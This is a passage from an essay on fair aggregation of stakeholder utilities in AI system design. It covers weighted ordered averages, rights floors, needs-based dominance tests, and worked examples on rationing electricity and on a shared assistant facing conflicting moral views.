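W(s) is the total weight on the worst-off share s of the population, and it rises from 0 to 1. With W(s) = s, the score is an average weighted by population. With W(s) = 1 − (1 − s)², W extends the standard Gini weights to entries of unequal size.

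Suppose the three people in the running example are organisations, the first with 2,000 members and the others with 1,000 each. Under B, the first organisation is the worst-off and represents half the population, so its weight is W(0.5) = 0.75. The other two have weights of 0.1875 and 0.0625. B scores 3.19, below C (5), D (4.56) and A (4.25), so it falls from second place with equal weights to last.

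These scores are the same as if person 1 were listed twice. Counting the entry double corrects the scores if it stands for twice as many people as each of the others, but is fraud if it stands for only one person. Population weights also remove the advantage of splitting into branches, as long as each member counts only once. If someone belongs to two associations, each could count them as half a member. But the developer still has to verify the membership figures, and a single utility per organisation hides any disagreement among its members.

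A weighted OWA leaves no more candidates than an unweighted one. Sorted dominance, however, becomes weaker if we compare utilities at every share of the population instead of at every position. With two organisations of different sizes and independent draws, this version ranks 58% of pairs, compared with 67% for ordinary sorting and 50% for Pareto dominance.

### Guarantees before sorting

If someone has a right that no gain to others can outweigh, a developer can set a floor for each person and reject every policy that fails to meet

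ui ≥ fi for every person i.

If the floor fi is the same for everyone, it limits only the lowest entry of the sorted vector, so identities don't matter. If floors differ, the developer needs to know who has which floor, but only at this stage.

The result can depend on whether the developer checks individual rights before or after sorting. Suppose person 1 in the running example has a right to at least 8. If the developer checks this floor first, only A and D meet it, and D Lorenz-dominates A, so the developer chooses D. If the developer sorts first, Lorenz dominance leaves only B and C. Both give person 1 less than 8, so no policy is left.

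Floors don't bring back any rejected candidates, because sorting still applies in full to the policies that pass. But too few policies may pass. If a policy has an independent 90% chance of meeting each person's floor, about 122 out of 1,000 policies will meet the floors of all 20 stakeholders. With 100 stakeholders, probably none will. Floors therefore have to be modest or apply only to a few people.

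### Sorting within groups

A developer who cares about some differences between people but not others can sort utilities within each group and keep the groups separate. One policy is then better than another only if it sorted-dominates in every group. With independent draws and g groups of m people each, two policies are comparable with probability 2/(m + 1)^g, which is 1.7% for two regions of ten people each. If the regions may also swap places, the probability rises to at most 3.3%.

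We can also calculate one score for each group and then combine the scores with an OWA. In the earlier example of the north and the south, half of the people get 8 and half get 2, and the losers are either spread evenly across both regions or all in the south. If we use the average within each region and the standard Gini weights across regions, the policy that spreads the losses scores 5 and the policy that concentrates them scores 3.5. But with the standard Gini weights at both stages, both policies score 3.5. To penalise the concentration of losses in the south, the weights across regions must favour the worse-off more strongly than the weights within them.

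### People with different needs

A developer may find it easier to measure what people receive, such as money or hours of electricity, than how well off it makes them. Sorting these amounts is misleading if people need different amounts. In 1987, the economists Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed a test, sequential generalized Lorenz dominance, that requires only a ranking of groups by need. *On bounded dominance criteria* (Ooghe and Lambert, 2005) summarises the procedure. We compare two policies by generalized Lorenz dominance, first for the neediest group, then for the two neediest groups together, and so on until we have included everyone. To pass the test, a policy has to be at least as good as the other at every step.

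For example, three plans might provide these hours of electricity per day to four homes, one of which has a frail resident who needs more heating:

| Plan | Home with frail resident | Other homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16, 16, 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 10, 16, 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 20, 20, 20 |

If we ignore needs, plans 1 and 2 tie, and plan 3 is better than both. The sequential test ranks plan 2 above plan 1 because the frail resident gets more and the plans tie across the four homes together. It also ranks plan 3 above plan 1. But it cannot rank plan 3 against plan 2, since under plan 3 the frail resident gets less while the four homes together do better.

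The test assumes that extra income is worth more to a needier household than to a less needy one with the same income, and that this difference shrinks as incomes rise. It assumes nothing about the size of the difference, so it has to allow for extreme views. Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy (2001), in *Welfare Comparisons With Bounded Equivalence Scales*, object that one such view gives a couple the same priority as a single person with a tenth of the couple's income. Because the test allows for such views, a transfer from a very rich household to a poor one with lower needs does not count as an improvement under the test. Ooghe (2004), in *Bounded Sequential Dominance Criteria*, calls this the main criticism of the approach.

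Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest setting bounds on needs. Experts may disagree about the exact ratio but agree that a couple needs between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much as a single person. Compared with a single person on $10,000, a couple on less than $13,000 then counts as poorer and a couple on more than $17,000 as richer. Only incomes in between remain in dispute, so the criterion can rank more pairs of distributions.

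Combining such bounds with the original test is difficult. Ooghe found that if all the assumptions hold at once, only average income matters, which defeats the purpose. Ooghe and Lambert avoided this result by allowing the value of the first unit of income to be infinite.

The following table shows how much of the reduction in candidates survives when a developer keeps some information about identity. It assumes 20 stakeholders and independent draws, and it uses sorted dominance at every step, including in the sequential test:

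| How the 20 stakeholders are compared | Pairs of policies ranked |
|---|---|
| Everyone separately (Pareto dominance) | 2 in a million |
| Ten groups of two | 0.003% |
| Four groups of five | 0.15% |
| Two groups of ten | 1.7% |
| One person separately, the other 19 sorted together | 5.0% |
| The neediest person first, then all 20 together | 6.3% |
| All 20 sorted together | 9.5% |

Keeping one person separate nearly halves the number of pairs that the comparison can rank. The sequential test loses fewer pairs because, when one policy sorted-dominates another, there is a 66% probability that the neediest person is also better off under the dominant policy. With Lorenz dominance at each step, the sequential test would rank at least as many pairs. But separating people into even a few groups prevents many pairs from being ranked, so a developer should keep a distinction only if swapping people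 across it would really matter.

### Dispatching electricity during a shortage

Suppose an AI system decides which homes lose power during a winter of shortages. Anonymity is plausible for most homes because they face the same kind of harm, households on the same tariff have similar claims, and the developer can add up each home's hours without power over the winter. Fake meters are also harder to create than fake online accounts. But a family of six and an empty holiday home each have one meter, so the developer should weight each meter by the number of residents.

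A patient who depends on a ventilator at home fails the swap test, even though a list of hours without power does not distinguish the patient from anyone else. Suppose the system cuts off every home twice during the winter, and the ventilator's backup battery fails in one power cut out of 1,000, killing the patient. The patient's risk of death is then about 1 in 500, which is 20 times the annual limit that HSE sets for the public. If 200 such patients live in the region, the expected number of deaths is 0.4. Any deaths would probably happen at different times, so a limit on accidents with 50 deaths would not prevent them.

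The specification can protect these patients without naming them by requiring that nobody who depends on a ventilator faces a risk of death from power cuts above 1 in 10,000 a year. With two cuts a year, the battery could fail at most once in 20,000 cuts. If the battery is less reliable, the system has to keep the home connected or cut its power less often. A stricter limit may well be appropriate, since HSE lists powering life support machines among the ways electricity prevents more deaths than it causes.

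This guarantee refers to a characteristic, so it also covers people who come to need a ventilator later. But it requires an accurate register. Patients missing from the register have no protection, and people who falsely claim to have a ventilator shift power cuts onto their neighbours. HSE similarly requires checking that the people actually at risk fit the hypothetical person's profile, with stricter measures if they don't.

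Once a policy meets this floor, the developer can apply the sequential test to homes whose needs differ by degree and sort the homes within each group. Comparing each of the 200 patients separately would again leave almost every policy undominated. If the shortage is so severe that no policy meets every floor, someone with the authority to relax a guarantee must decide which one.

### A shared assistant and conflicting moral views

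Suppose that ten people share an AI assistant, and one of them asks it for help with preparing a religious festival. The other nine disapprove of the religion and would prefer the assistant to refuse. Their utilities might be as follows:

| Response | Person who asks | Each of the other nine | Total | Standard Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | 5 | 53 | 5.03 |
| Refuse | 2 | 6 | 56 | 5.24 |

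Neither response sorted-dominates the other. Refusing has the higher total utility, and it also scores higher under the standard Gini weights, even though these give the worst-off person 19 times the weight of the best-off. Leximin favours helping unless one of the nine reports a utility below 2 if the assistant helps, so the result depends on how strongly people claim to disapprove.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a calculation meant to treat people as equals should exclude "external preferences", preferences about what others receive or do. If we exclude the nine people's wishes about someone else's religion, they have 5 either way, and helping Pareto-dominates refusing.

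However, some moral objections are not external preferences that a developer can exclude. If someone asks for help with hurting an animal, other users may object on the animal's behalf. They are claiming that the animal is a stakeholder, so adding their own discomfort to the utility vector misrepresents the objection. Sorting the utilities cannot settle who counts as a stakeholder.

The other conditions are also doubtful. Bachmann and colleagues allow stakeholders to state their preferences in ordinary language, which a reward model can convert into utilities. Such a model might assign the same utility to a mild preference for formal language and the conviction that an answer is gravely wrong. False identities are also a problem if the assistant is open to the public, because one person can create a hundred accounts.

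Anonymity is still reasonable for some parts of the same assistant. The developer could measure how often it answers each user's factual questions correctly, sort these rates and require a minimum for the worst-served user, whatever that user's moral views. If a response affects only the person who asked, the assistant can often give different users different answers instead of combining their preferences.

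When the group needs a single answer, taking turns may help. Bachmann and colleagues describe a form of proportionality in which a subgroup with 30% of the stakeholders can influence at least 30% of decisions. This could work for the style of a shared newsletter or the choice of topics. Taking turns is much less convincing for advice on assisted dying, because people who believe the advice is gravely wrong won't regard control over the newsletter as compensation.
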